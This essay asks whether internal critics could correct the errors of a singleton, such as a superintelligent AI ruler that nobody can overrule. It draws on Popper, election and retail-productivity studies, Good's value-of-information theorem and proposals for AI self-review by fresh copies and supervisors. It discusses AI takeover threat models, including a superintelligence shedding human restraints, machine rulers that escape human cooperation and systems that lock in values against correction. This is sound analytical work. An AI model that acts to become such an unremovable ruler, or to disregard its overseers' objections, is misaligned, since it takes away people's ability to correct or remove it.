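# Criticism without power: whether dissent that the center can overrule corrects errors

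## A ruler without rivals and the critics inside it

A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the highest-level decisions and nobody can threaten it. A world government could be one, and so could an artificial intelligence far more capable than people. Today, outsiders end many of the mistakes that governments and firms make when citizens and customers leave, lenders refuse further credit, voters choose someone else, or rivals win. A singleton would make mistakes too, as any ruler does, but it would have no outsiders. Some writers have therefore proposed that it keep internal critics, people or AI systems who look for faults in its plans. There is no agreement on whether such critics could correct anything if the ruler were free to ignore them.

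The problem used to be speculation about the far future. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, estimated a chance of about one in three that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, will exist within a year if developers do not slow down. In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. For now there are many rivals. Ajeya Cotra (2026) observed in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another in what their systems can do.

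### What counts as a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In his definition, the agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The first power matters more for critics, because a ruler who can put down every internal threat can certainly disregard internal criticism.

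Bostrom's examples of arrangements that fit the definition include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a human mind copied onto a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. He also allowed for cases such as a moral code whose followers favor one another so consistently that refusing to adopt it stops being worthwhile. But a world government with independent space colonies within reach would not qualify.

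A singleton could contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, although *Singleton*, a reference entry on the rationalist forum LessWrong, adds that this variety would have to stay within strict limits. Bostrom thought that a machine singleton might even deliberately create internal diversity if that helped it achieve its goals. He warned against assuming that every singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination and a tendency to expand their own powers. So the record of ministries that buried bad news does not by itself show that a superintelligent ruler would do the same.

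The center is the top-level decision process whose errors are in question, whether it is a person, a body or an AI. In a democratic world republic, voters could dismiss officials who erred, and the republic would continue. Only an error shared by most of the world's voters would have nobody in a position to stop it. A ruling machine, however, is itself the center, so dismissing it would end its supremacy, which by definition it can prevent.

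People still have reasons to want a singleton. Bostrom expected one to solve coordination problems that separate powers may never solve, including arms races and a wasteful scramble to colonize space. He thought a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, and that better surveillance and other security technologies might then make it permanent.

### The protections that would disappear

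The main risk of a singleton, in Bostrom's account, is that it turns out bad. States can turn bad too, but a bad singleton ruins all of civilization rather than one part of it. When one state among many fails, he wrote, several processes limit the damage. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors. Other states may invade it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and scientific progress from abroad may eventually filter in, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. "These protective mechanisms would not operate in a bad singleton," he wrote.

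Invasion, emigration and economic defeat put pressure on a government whatever its leaders believe. Imported ideas and foreign examples instead work by changing the minds of the leaders or of people who might overthrow them. A singleton could try to produce such ideas and examples internally, and Bostrom suggested in passing that a good singleton might maintain an ecology of different societies for this purpose. But the singleton could stop maintaining those societies whenever it chose, so they could not force it to change as an invading army could.

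Opponents of world government have focused on particular items in the list. Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, treats the loss of emigration as central. People harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* puts it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), described a slower mechanism. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders finds successors who still believe in it. While free countries exist, the regime has to expose those successors to foreign influences that weaken their belief, because a country that shuts itself off falls dangerously behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not need to stay open.

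It is hard to establish how much these pressures mattered in the past. *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government, describes competing regimes as safety valves. It asks, without answering, whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France, and whether the Eastern bloc regimes would have collapsed without the mass exodus of their populations. It also lists despotic regimes that improved from the inside, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin's death and China after Mao's, which are evidence against any claim that only outsiders correct a tyranny. This evidence is imperfect because both countries had powerful rivals throughout and both improved after the ruler died, whereas a machine ruler need not die. Isolated societies would make a cleaner test. The essay suggests Tokugawa Japan and some periods of Chinese and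 Roman history, but acknowledges that there is no good historical example of a large, isolated and recent democracy.

An AI ruler could also escape a restraint that is missing from Bostrom's list. Human rulers need soldiers who follow orders, officials who carry out policies and citizens who comply, and when enough of them refuse, the ruler cannot act. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, warns that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people whose cooperation rulers used to need. An AI ruler with machine soldiers might depend on nobody, whereas a human world dictator would still depend on people who could refuse.

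*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a superintelligence that does not care about human interests and removes the restraints on it one at a time. At first, humans can credibly punish it. In the next case they no longer can, but it must compete with rivals for what humans produce. The model then removes the rivals, and in the bleakest case the superintelligence has no long-term stake in humanity's future either. The sequence separates two easily confused reasons for restraint. One is the force that others can use against a ruler, and the other, which is the only one left once the rivals are gone, is the ruler's own interest in the people it rules.

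### Finding an error and stopping it

Correcting an error takes three steps: someone finds it, the decision-maker accepts that it is an error, and the action stops. In ordinary life these follow one another so quickly that they look like a single event, as when a colleague points out a wrong figure and the author agrees and changes it. If the author disagrees, the error has been found but the other two steps don't follow.

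A critic can find an error and may persuade the decision-maker to accept that it is one, though that depends on the decision-maker as well as on the argument. But criticism alone cannot stop an action that the decision-maker still believes in. That requires what is usually called enforcement, meaning whatever stops an error when the one who made it does not accept that it is an error.

Four outside checks do much of the enforcing in the present world:

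- **Exit** means leaving, or withdrawing one's money, labor or custom. The economist Albert Hirschman contrasted it with voice, which means staying and complaining.
- **Bankruptcy** takes a firm's assets out of its managers' control when it cannot pay its debts.
- **Electoral defeat** removes officials from power on a date they do not choose, whether or not they think the voters were right.
- **Rival power** is another state, company or army strong enough to overtake the one that erred, or to resist or conquer it.

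Outside checks such as bankruptcy, elections and conquest can stop an action even if nobody accepts, or has worked out, that it was a mistake. A bankrupt airline stops flying its empty routes even if its founder still believes in them, and a firm may fail before anybody knows what it was doing wrong. For the same reason, these checks don't reliably single out mistakes. Voters can throw out a good government, and a strong neighbor can conquer a well-run country.

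Lists of checks and balances often mix institutions that find errors with institutions that can enforce a correction. Anthropic names elections, courts, a free press and institutional oversight as checks that make power accountable. A newspaper can find an error and publish it, but nothing stops unless voters, judges or officials act on the story. A court can order the action to stop, and in a working state the order holds even when the government disagrees with it. An internal critic starts in the same position as the newspaper. It can object, and whether it can do more depends on how the center has set it up.

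### A climate plan and its reviewer

Suppose that a superintelligent AI rules the world and is about to make an irreversible change to the climate. The AI runs reviewers, separate AI processes that search its plans for faults, and one of them concludes that the climate model behind the plan is wrong. Even if the reviewer is right, whether the plan goes ahead depends on what the ruling AI does with that conclusion. No other state is left to ground the plan's aircraft, no creditor can call in a loan, no election is due, and nobody can move somewhere the change won't reach.

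The reviewer could realistically find a faulty model. The nearest real proposal is solar radiation modification, which would cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space, for instance by injecting particles into the stratosphere. Most of the evidence about its effects comes from computer models. Recent estimates of the injection rate needed for a given amount of cooling differ by more than a factor of two, according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, and the models cannot yet reliably predict regional effects. Participants in a workshop held by the British research agency ARIA (2025) looked at how such schemes might interact with tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system shifts into a different state. They acknowledged that current models do not fully represent the relevant physical processes. A superintelligence would presumably have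 better models, but it would also be attempting something larger.

The ruling AI and its reviewer also could not settle the matter by waiting to see who was right, because by the time they knew, it would be far too late to stop an irreversible plan. Instruments should detect particles in the stratosphere within days of an injection, and their effect on the planet's energy budget after about a year. But the Royal Society estimates that it might take decades to confidently detect a change in surface temperature, because the climate varies so much naturally.

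The imagined plan is harder to reverse than the real proposal. If people stopped solar radiation modification, the climate would return close to its unmodified state within one to two decades, although such a rapid change would probably do serious damage if the cooling had been large. The example needs a lasting change, such as one that pushes an ice sheet past a tipping point.

So far, the ruling AI has made an error of fact, a false belief about the world. The plan could also contain an error of aim, a mistaken goal or standard of judgment. Solar radiation modification might lower the average global temperature as intended and still make rainfall worse in some regions. An AI that counted only the global average would score that outcome as a success. Even if its model were flawless, farmers whose monsoon had failed would be right to call the plan a mistake. Anthropic makes a similar distinction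 when it concedes that training may leave its own models with "mistaken beliefs or flawed values", possibly without their being aware of it.

When the ruling AI's model is wrong, the reviewer can appeal to the AI's own desire for the plan to work, but when its goal is wrong, the AI will judge the objection by that same goal. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) concludes that because there is only one singleton, its makers have a single attempt at aligning it, that is, at giving it goals that are good by human lights. That follows if nobody can repair a singleton's goals once it rules, and whether an internal critic could do so is part of what is in dispute.

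It also matters whether the reviewer's conclusion is advisory or binding. The center can weigh an advisory conclusion and then discard it, but a binding one takes effect even if the center disagrees. For example, the aircraft might have to stay on the ground until the reviewer withdraws its objection. A ruling AI might follow its reviewers' advice every time for a thousand years, but it would still be deciding each time whether to follow it.

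People who have considered cases like this tend toward one of three views. Some think societies correct serious errors by replacing the people who made them, so a ruler nobody can replace will keep its errors however good its reviewers are. Others think a center that wants to be right needs only good advice, perhaps from critical copies of itself, because it has every reason to ground the aircraft once a reviewer has shown it the fault. Still others think internal critics can enforce their conclusions as long as they have decision rights, meaning the authority to settle particular questions such as whether the aircraft take off.

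## First view: errors are corrected by replacing those who made them

People who take this view would expect the reviewer's warning about the climate plan to have no effect, however good its evidence, because nobody could take power away from the AI that made the plan.

### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the idea its best-known form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. He wrote the book in New Zealand around the time of the Second World War and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, called it part of his "war effort". In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) complained that people had missed the point of the book's theory of democracy because it was so simple.

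Popper asked how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He wanted this question to replace "who should rule?", which he said political thinkers had asked from Plato to Marx. Plato's answer was the best people, medieval Christians thought it was God acting through his legitimate representatives, and Marx saw a choice between workers and capitalists. These older answers assume that a well-chosen ruler will rule well, whereas Popper assumed that any ruler may turn out badly, including one the people chose.

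Popper's argument rested on the harm a dictator can do when nobody can remove him, not on a claim that majorities are usually right when they dismiss a government. He applied it to benevolent dictators too, because they take responsibility away from everybody else. Giving a superintelligent ruler the best goals its makers can devise is another answer to Plato's question of who should rule. It leaves Popper's question of how to remove bad rulers unanswered, because nobody could dismiss the ruler if the makers got the goals wrong.

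The physicist David Deutsch later reworded the criterion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). In his version, good political institutions make it as easy as possible to detect that a ruler or policy is a mistake, and to remove either without violence. Because this version includes detection, critics have a role even if criticism alone corrects little. It also covers policies, so a court that strikes down a bad law removes a mistake even though the government that passed it stays in office. Taken literally, then, the criterion requires a power to remove errors, and dismissing the ruler is only one way to do that.

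Popper also thought that losing office improves a party, and he favored two-party systems for this reason. A party that loses there tends to take the defeat seriously and may reform its aims. After two or three defeats in a row, its search for new ideas may become frantic, which he considered healthy. Where many parties share power in coalitions, a party that loses 5% or 10% of the vote treats the loss as a passing dip in popularity, and it may stay in government with the help of a small partner. Popper wrote that election day should be "a Day of Judgment", but in a coalition system no party is held responsible.

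Every large party has members who think its program is wrong, and they may have been saying so for years. If Popper was right, the leaders start to listen once the program has lost them an election, so the internal criticism works because of an outside event. His claim also covers errors of aim, since he expected defeated parties to change their aims. But he offered it as an observation about Britain and the United States, without data, and defeated parties have sometimes blamed the newspapers or the voters.

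Voters can also remove the wrong people. Project Syndicate's *Democracy Without Democrats* raises the case in which the rulers who lose power are the ones who believed in democracy. Popper answered that no majority, however large, is entitled to abolish the rules that let people dismiss a government. But somebody would still have to stop a majority that tried.

### What changes when an incumbent loses

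It is hard to measure whether replacing rulers does any good, because governments tend to lose when things are already going badly, and a recovery afterward might have come anyway. To address this problem, Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *Electoral Turnovers*, collected 2,488 presidential and parliamentary elections held in 201 countries between 1946 and 2018, and compared countries where the incumbent narrowly lost with countries where the incumbent narrowly won. Governments that narrowly lose are much like those that narrowly win, so if the two groups of countries then diverge, the election result is the likely cause.

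Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The equation is

ΔY = α + β₁X + β₂XT + γT + ε

where X is the challenger's margin of victory, which is negative if the challenger lost, and T is 1 if the incumbent lost and 0 otherwise. ΔY is the change in some outcome, such as inflation, from the year before the election to the average of the four years after it. The terms in X allow for a gradual relationship between the margin and what follows, and ε is everything the equation leaves out. That leaves γ as the sudden jump at a margin of zero, which is the estimated effect of turning the incumbent out.

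The defeat of an incumbent raised an index of national performance by 0.28 standard deviations. If such changes followed a bell curve, that would move a country from the middle of the range to about the 61st percentile. The index combines the economy, human development and the quality of democracy. On the economy alone, the gain was 0.27. Inflation improved by 0.43 and trade by 0.25, but the effect on growth in income per person was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. A party can lose an election and still keep power through a coalition, so Marx and colleagues also estimated the effect of an actual change of leader or ruling party, which was larger, at 0.34.

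An incumbent who could rig a close count would spoil the comparison. The sample as a whole showed no sign of this. Signs of rigging did appear in elections that experts had rated as unfair, but leaving those out hardly changed the results. A more important limit is that 84% of the close elections, those decided by five points or less, were held in democracies.

The gains do not seem to come from choosing better people. Marx and colleagues used the change in a leader's vote share at the following election as a rough measure of the leader's quality, and successful challengers scored no higher than re-elected incumbents. Challengers also did not consistently come from the left or the right. But the shift in spending, taxes and debt was 0.21 standard deviations larger after a turnover, though this estimate is only weakly significant, and the shifts went in no particular direction.

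Turnovers helped most where the economy had been doing badly. In countries where inflation had been above the median before the election, a turnover improved it by 0.92 standard deviations, while elsewhere the effect was close to zero. For unemployment, the effects were 0.71 and 0.04. This looks much like error correction by people who had no particular stake in the old policy.

Perceived corruption also fell after a turnover, by 0.16 to 0.44 standard deviations depending on the measure, and the gap widened over the term. Marx and colleagues concluded that new leaders have more to prove, while long-serving leaders have less to gain from behaving well and may be worn out. Term limits do not explain the pattern, because turnovers also helped in parliamentary systems, which almost never have them.

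Part of this gain might not apply to an AI ruler, since a machine need not tire or take bribes. But an AI ruler might still be slow to abandon a failing policy. The election data cannot show whether this slowness comes from human vanity or from something any planner would share, such as trust in the reasoning that produced the plan.

The estimate also leaves out the effect of the threat of removal, which was part of what Popper valued. The incumbents who narrowly won had faced the voters too, and had governed for years knowing that they would. The comparison therefore measures only what a change of government adds in countries where removal is already possible. A singleton's center would face neither removal nor the threat of it.

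Removal may matter more where other restraints are weak. Turnovers improved performance by 0.33 standard deviations in countries where courts and legislatures did little to constrain the executive, compared with 0.15 where they did more, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

A common complaint about elections is that voters punish leaders for bad luck. Marx and colleagues tested this with the world price of oil, which few governments control. Rising prices hurt countries that import oil and falling prices hurt countries that export it, so they could identify elections in which the incumbent had been unlucky. Challengers did about two percentage points better in these elections. Voting out the unlucky incumbents still improved the country's performance, by 0.13 to 0.19 standard deviations, somewhat less than in the full sample.

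Elections are also slow, and this objection is harder to answer. Voters have to wait for election day, and the benefits of a turnover then start small and build until about the third year. A country can tolerate that delay when the problem is inflation, but with the climate plan, voters might remove the planners a year after the ice sheet had passed its tipping point. Popper's criterion limits how long a bad ruler can keep doing harm, but it prevents a single irreversible act only if fear of dismissal deters the ruler. A rival state could ground the aircraft at once, but that might require starting a war.

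### Correction without understanding

Elections depend at least partly on what voters think went wrong. The economist Armen Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, described a process that could correct errors even if nobody understood them. Economists usually assumed that firms choose the most profitable action. Alchian replied that a firm facing an uncertain future cannot know which action that is, because every option has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. To survive in the market, a firm only has to make an actual profit. Firms that lose money disappear, however carefully they reasoned, and firms that make money survive, even if by accident.

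In his illustration, thousands of travelers set out from Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might praise their drivers for foresight. If the gasoline supplies then move to another road, some of the cars stranded there can start again. Traffic shifts to the road with gas, although no driver has changed course, found a mistake or admitted one.

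The process needs many travelers on different roads. A singleton would be like a single car. If it took the wrong road, nobody would be on the right one, and its driver would have to work out the mistake by thinking, which drivers in the larger group never had to do.

Alchian acknowledged that a firm may owe its survival to luck, even if it has lasted a century. He used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss draws level. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if they left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would be playing after a thousand years. The share of unfinished games falls only with the square root of the number of tosses, so playing a hundred times as long still leaves about a tenth as many pairs.

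We therefore need evidence to tell how well markets separate good practice from luck. In *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth*, the economists Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2002) followed American shops through the censuses of 1987, 1992 and 1997. About 1.5 million shops were open at any one time, employing nearly 20 million people. The economists measured a shop's productivity as its sales per hour of work, adjusted for inflation.

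They then divided the growth in productivity among its sources. Stores that stay open can improve, or better stores can take on a larger share of the work. Productivity also rises when stores that are more productive than the old average open, or when less productive ones close. For example, if a store provides 1% of an industry's working hours and is 25% less productive than average, closing it raises the industry's productivity by about 0.25%.

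Virtually all of the productivity growth over the decade came from better stores opening and worse ones closing. Improvements inside stores that stayed open contributed less than a fifth, and other changes among those stores largely canceled out. Among warehouse clubs and similar discount stores, productivity rose by 23% even though the stores that stayed open lowered it. Heavy competitive pressure did not make the managers of those stores improve.

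The pattern of openings and closures closely matches Alchian's account. New stores appeared about equally often at every level of productivity, as if their founders had chosen their methods at random, but less productive stores were more likely to close. Of the stores in the least productive fifth in 1987, 70.3% were gone ten years later, compared with 39.2% of those in the most productive fifth. The market therefore also lost many of its best stores, though some of them must have closed for reasons unrelated to performance, such as an owner retiring.

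Retail is a favorable case for this argument. In American manufacturing, openings and closures accounted for only about 30% of productivity growth over a comparable period. Sales per hour is also a crude measure because it excludes what the shop paid for its goods. Foster and colleagues asked readers to treat their results as exploratory.

Later decades look different even in retail. Smith, Blackwood and colleagues (2024), in *Productivity Dispersion and Structural Change in Retail Trade*, extended the same accounting to 2017. The table gives their figures for how many percentage points each source added to productivity over a decade.

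| Source of growth | 1987–1997 | 1997–2007 | 2007–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores that stayed open | 3.7 | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| New stores of existing firms | 8.0 | 12.6 | 3.0 |
| Stores of new firms | 1.9 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Closures by firms that survived | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Closures of firms that died | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Total | 18.6 | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Stores that stayed open provided 20% of the growth in the first decade and more than 40% in each of the next two. Openings and closures provided the other 80% in the first decade, somewhat less than in the earlier study, partly because the government had changed its definition of retail. Between 1997 and 2007, stores that national chains kept open became 26% more productive on average. Some large firms learned to do better with the stores they had, so organizations can improve without being replaced by new ones.

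### Whether a firm can do this to itself

Much of the replacement of retail stores in the 1990s happened inside firms. On a scale where stores that lasted the whole decade had a productivity of 100 in 1987, Foster and colleagues found that new stores opened by existing firms scored 111 ten years later, while those opened by new firms scored 93. Existing firms also supplied most of the productivity gain from openings. About a fifth of the movement of jobs between stores, beyond what overall growth required, took place within a single firm. A later article by Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, gives a disproportionate role to the replacement of unproductive single-store firms by productive new stores of large national chains.

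This matters for a singleton because a head office can apparently do on purpose some of what a market does unplanned. It can try several kinds of store, expand the ones that work and close the rest. A world ruler could do the same with its provinces or research projects, even without rivals.

Head offices seem willing to shut their own stores. The stores that surviving firms closed had a productivity of 89 on the same scale, compared with 75 for stores that disappeared along with their firms. Foster and colleagues inferred that surviving firms hold their stores to a higher standard and close some that an independent owner might have kept open. An owner with only one store has more reason to keep it open than a distant manager does.

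But closures of this kind added little. In the figures from Smith and colleagues, they account for about 11% of the gain from all closures over the thirty years. The rest came from whole firms going under, a process that no head office controlled. The small share doesn't necessarily mean that chains were reluctant to close stores, because they may have had few terrible ones.

When a head office closes a branch, it corrects a subordinate. If the mistake is in the head office's own plan for the whole chain, closing branches one at a time will not fix it. Somebody has to replace the management, or the firm has to fail. The same would be true of a ruling AI that shut down unsuccessful projects but kept the false belief behind all of them.

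These firms were also under pressure from competitors. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm whose work Foster and colleagues cite, found that competition from Wal-Mart pushed other retailers to copy its technology and methods. Every chain in the data had competitors, and a chain that kept too many bad stores risked failing, as other firms had. The studies therefore can't show what a head office would do without this pressure.

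Competition also gave the head offices a measure of success. A store's sales are informative because its customers could have shopped elsewhere. A singleton comparing its provinces would have to choose its own measure, and if it chose badly, it might expand the worst provinces and close the best. Internal replacement could correct factual errors, such as a mistaken belief about which farming method yields more grain, but not a measure that tracked the wrong goal.

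### Leaving and complaining

Nigeria's state railway came closer to having nothing to fear. According to the economist Susan Helper, Albert Hirschman arrived at his theory of exit and voice as responses to decline in firms, organizations and states by reflecting on the railway's worsening service.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman treated both exit and voice as signals that could help an organization recover. For Alchian, customers who leave a bad firm help put it out of business, and better firms replace it. Hirschman was interested in the firm that notices the departures and improves in time. This works best when some customers leave quickly, which warns the firm, while others stay long enough to keep it in business as it responds.

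Shippers who were unhappy with the railway's service switched to trucks. The government covered the railway's losses, so their exit did not threaten the managers, who did little about the warning. The railway also lost its best critics, because the shippers who left were the ones most likely to have complained effectively.

The power to leave may not always help. Under a singleton nobody could leave, so the ablest critics would have to stay and would have strong reason to speak up. But they also couldn't credibly threaten to leave, and Hirschman thought that such a threat can make managers listen. Economists have since modeled this relation formally.

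### Decay without rivals

The economist Robin Hanson extends the argument from single organizations to the whole world. In *Will World Government Rot?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he observed that some systems improve with age while others decay. Life as a whole keeps accumulating innovations, and so do industries with many competing firms. Individual organisms age and die. Large pieces of software become so tangled that programmers eventually throw them out and start again. Legal codes grow more complex, older firms grow more slowly, and empires fall. Industries that a few firms dominate innovate much less.

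In nearly all of these examples, the parts decay but the whole survives because others replace them. When an old program becomes unmanageable, a new one takes its place, and when an empire falls, its neighbors carry on. A world government would be both the part and the whole, so if it decayed, nothing outside it could replace it. Hanson added that a government with no outside competitors is freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself, while its factions fight over the spoils.

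Hanson raised this as a question and did not claim to have shown that world government must decay. The comparisons are loose, and some allow for repair from inside. Hanson himself gives the example of the emperor Justinian, who had Roman law reorganized and simplified. A superintelligence might be much better than any emperor or software company at simplifying its own rules. Hanson also wondered whether a world government could avoid decay by staying simple, with few connections between its parts.

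However, keeping rivals has a drawback, which may be very serious. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi describes how competition can produce a world that almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. No hunter-gatherer band could have stopped this by refusing to farm, because its neighbors would have driven it out.

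So the same mechanism that removes bad stores had spread a way of life that made people sicker. Competition selects for whatever wins, which may be bad for everyone. Nuclear weapons are a similar problem today, because states would all be safer without them but cannot agree to give them up. Bostrom expected a singleton to solve coordination problems like these. Nuclear weapons also weaken the claim that having rivals protects against irreversible mistakes, because a nuclear war between rivals would be such a mistake.

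Assadi points out that people can also set up competition on purpose, as they do with markets and elections. A world government could forbid war but keep both, which would give it many of the benefits of replacement at lower levels without the arms races. But the center could cancel those contests whenever they threatened it, just as it could stop maintaining Bostrom's ecology of societies. This objection is weaker against a democratic world republic than against a ruling machine.

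Hanson has since come to worry about a world government that does not decay. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, he considered what might happen if a world government adopted futarchy, his proposal for choosing policies with betting markets. People would agree on a measurable goal, and traders would then bet on which policies would best achieve it. Such a government could be very good at discovering that a policy would not work. But if its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible and keep its residents content, it might prevent any rival from arising while changes in culture shrank the population comfortably toward extinction. The betting markets would accurately predict how well each policy served that goal, but no other government would be left to pursue a better one.

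## Second view: a center that wants to be right needs only good advice

People who hold the second view think the railway managers, retailers and governments in the evidence so far needed outside pressure because they were human. A human ruler may ignore critics out of pride, for fear that admitting a mistake will help an opponent, or for lack of time to read every objection. A ruling AI need not be proud, would have no opponents, and could run another copy of itself to study each complaint. Unlike a prime minister, it could admit an error without risking its job.

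Bostrom's warning against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of human bureaucracies leaves room for a ruler like this. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine somewhat smarter than people that would control surveillance systems and robots worldwide. It would hold back dangerous technologies for up to 200 years while humanity decided what it wanted from more powerful AI. It would be built with a strong inhibition against doing anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Nobody could overrule it, but it would have a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggested that it was misinterpreting its goals. Goertzel saw no reason why it should become a tyrant, since he considered the saying that power corrupts "a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems."

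### Why a sound objection should be welcome

Suppose the AI behind the climate plan makes 1,000 plans of this kind, of which 900 are sound and 100 are faulty. It gains 10 units of whatever it cares about from each sound plan it carries out and loses 50 from each faulty one. If it carries out all of them, it gains 4 units per plan on average. Suppose it then adds reviewers, who object to 90 of the faulty plans but also, mistakenly, to 90 of the sound ones. If the AI drops every plan that draws an objection, its average gain across the 1,000 plans rises to 7.6 units. By its own measure, it does much better by following the objections, even though half of them are wrong.

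The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967. In symbols,

max E[U(action)] ≤ E[max E[U(action) | evidence]]

where U is how much the planner values the result, E is an average weighted by the planner's own probabilities, and "max" means picking the best action. On the left the planner chooses at once, and on the right it looks at some free evidence first. Looking cannot lower the average, because the planner could always look and then do what it would have done anyway. If there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision, looking raises the average.

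*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions. The planner's actions must not change the probabilities of the things it is uncertain about, the planner must expect to act later as it would now want to act given what it learns, and its probabilities must meet a technical condition. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem is not a platitude and may even be false, and that the better advice is to make one's action depend on the answer to a question. For a ruling AI with a reviewer's report, the two pieces of advice are usually equivalent.

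Advice can also do better than a veto. If the reviewers could forbid plans, they would block all 90 sound plans they had misjudged. An AI that only had to consider their objections might see which ones were mistaken and go ahead with those plans. If it judged every objection correctly, it would gain 8.5 units per plan instead of 7.6.

Jürgen Habermas gave the best-known description of argument that works without power. Habermas (1998) wrote in *Communicative Ethics* that in a rational discussion all relevant contributions get a hearing, and only "the unforced force of the better argument" decides whether people say yes or no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes the ideal as critical discussion, free of social and economic pressures, among people who treat each other as equals. A reviewer that the ruling AI can switch off is hardly its equal. But inequality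 spoils human discussion partly because the weaker side is afraid to speak, and an AI reviewer need not be afraid.

Habermas conceded that there is "no direct route" from agreement to action, because people who know what is right may still give in to other motives. A well-built AI might not have this weakness of will, in which case it would ground the aircraft once it accepted that its climate model was wrong.

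### A review by fresh copies

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most detailed sketch of how an AI government might check itself. It concludes that an institution run by AI of roughly human ability could probably pursue the same values for millions of years. The main internal danger it identifies is that an AI has to keep learning to act competently, and what it learns might gradually change its values.

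In this scheme, the institution stores its original goal in one or more minds, which may be AI systems or digital emulations of people. When a decision is unfamiliar or the stakes are high, it starts a fresh copy of such a mind. The copy remembers nothing since the beginning, so its values have had no chance to drift. The institution tells it only what it needs to judge the case.

That briefing could slant the verdict, so the institution starts many copies and gives each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. Some copies advise on how to brief the others, and then they all compare their views. If their verdicts depend on the order of the arguments, that is a sign that something irrelevant is influencing them.

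The institution can also ask many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds to judge the question independently, and follow the majority. Finnveden and colleagues say this removes effectively random drift. If one copy in fifty has picked up an odd preference, the other 49 outvote it.

In everyday work, AI systems that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. An AI engineer might spend months on a problem while a copy that has spent far less time on it has to approve every new design. The supervisor may not follow all the details, but it can stop anything catastrophic. Supervisors can also put the engineer through simulated crises, inspect its internal computations and reset it to an earlier state.

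This would be a better review than most governments have. If the AI that designed the climate plan had come to care more about finishing its project than about the weather, fresh copies would probably notice. The supervisors can also block the work of the systems below them, but nobody has that power over the central interpretation of the goal. When it is unclear how the goal applies, a central source decides, and the rest of the institution follows.

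The scheme is also meant to keep values the same. It treats a departure from the original as a possible corruption, so the copies would protect the original goal even if it was mistaken. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could suppress changes that come from reflection along with changes that nobody wants. They suggest that an institution might instead resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as moral reflection or democratic votes.

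### Three chances multiplied

Let d be the chance that reviewers find an error, a the chance that the center accepts a correct objection once they have raised it, and e the chance that the center then stops the action. The chance that advice corrects the error is

d × a × e

Suppose that the reviewers find 90% of errors, and that the ruling AI accepts 30% of their correct objections and acts on all those it accepts. It then corrects 27% of errors (0.9 × 0.3 × 1). Adding reviewers until they find 99% of errors would raise this only to about 30%, the most that even perfect reviewers could achieve at that acceptance rate. If the AI instead kept the original reviewers and accepted 90% of their correct objections, it would correct 81% of errors.

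Whether a second attempt helps depends on why a is low. If the AI rejects 70% of good objections because it reads carelessly, reviewers can repeat the objections, and after five independent attempts it would have accepted about 83% of them. But if it rejects them because they fail its test of a good objection, they will fail every time. And if the plan is irreversible, there may be no time for a second attempt.

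The AI could make *a* equal to 1 by accepting every objection, but then it would also act on the mistaken ones. The commenter jimrandomh made this point about Goertzel's proposal under Althaus's LessWrong post *LINK* (2011). The commenter wrote that it is very hard to make an AI open to better interpretations of its goals without also opening it to worse ones, so the mandate to be open-minded was a security hole. Advice therefore works only if the center can tell good objections from bad ones. The table shows how much this ability matters, using the same 1,000 imaginary plans.

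| What the AI does with objections | Faulty plans carried out | Sound plans lost | Average value per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 100 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Accepts 30% of the correct ones and no mistaken ones | 73 | 0 | 5.35 |
| Drops every plan that draws an objection | 10 | 90 | 7.6 |
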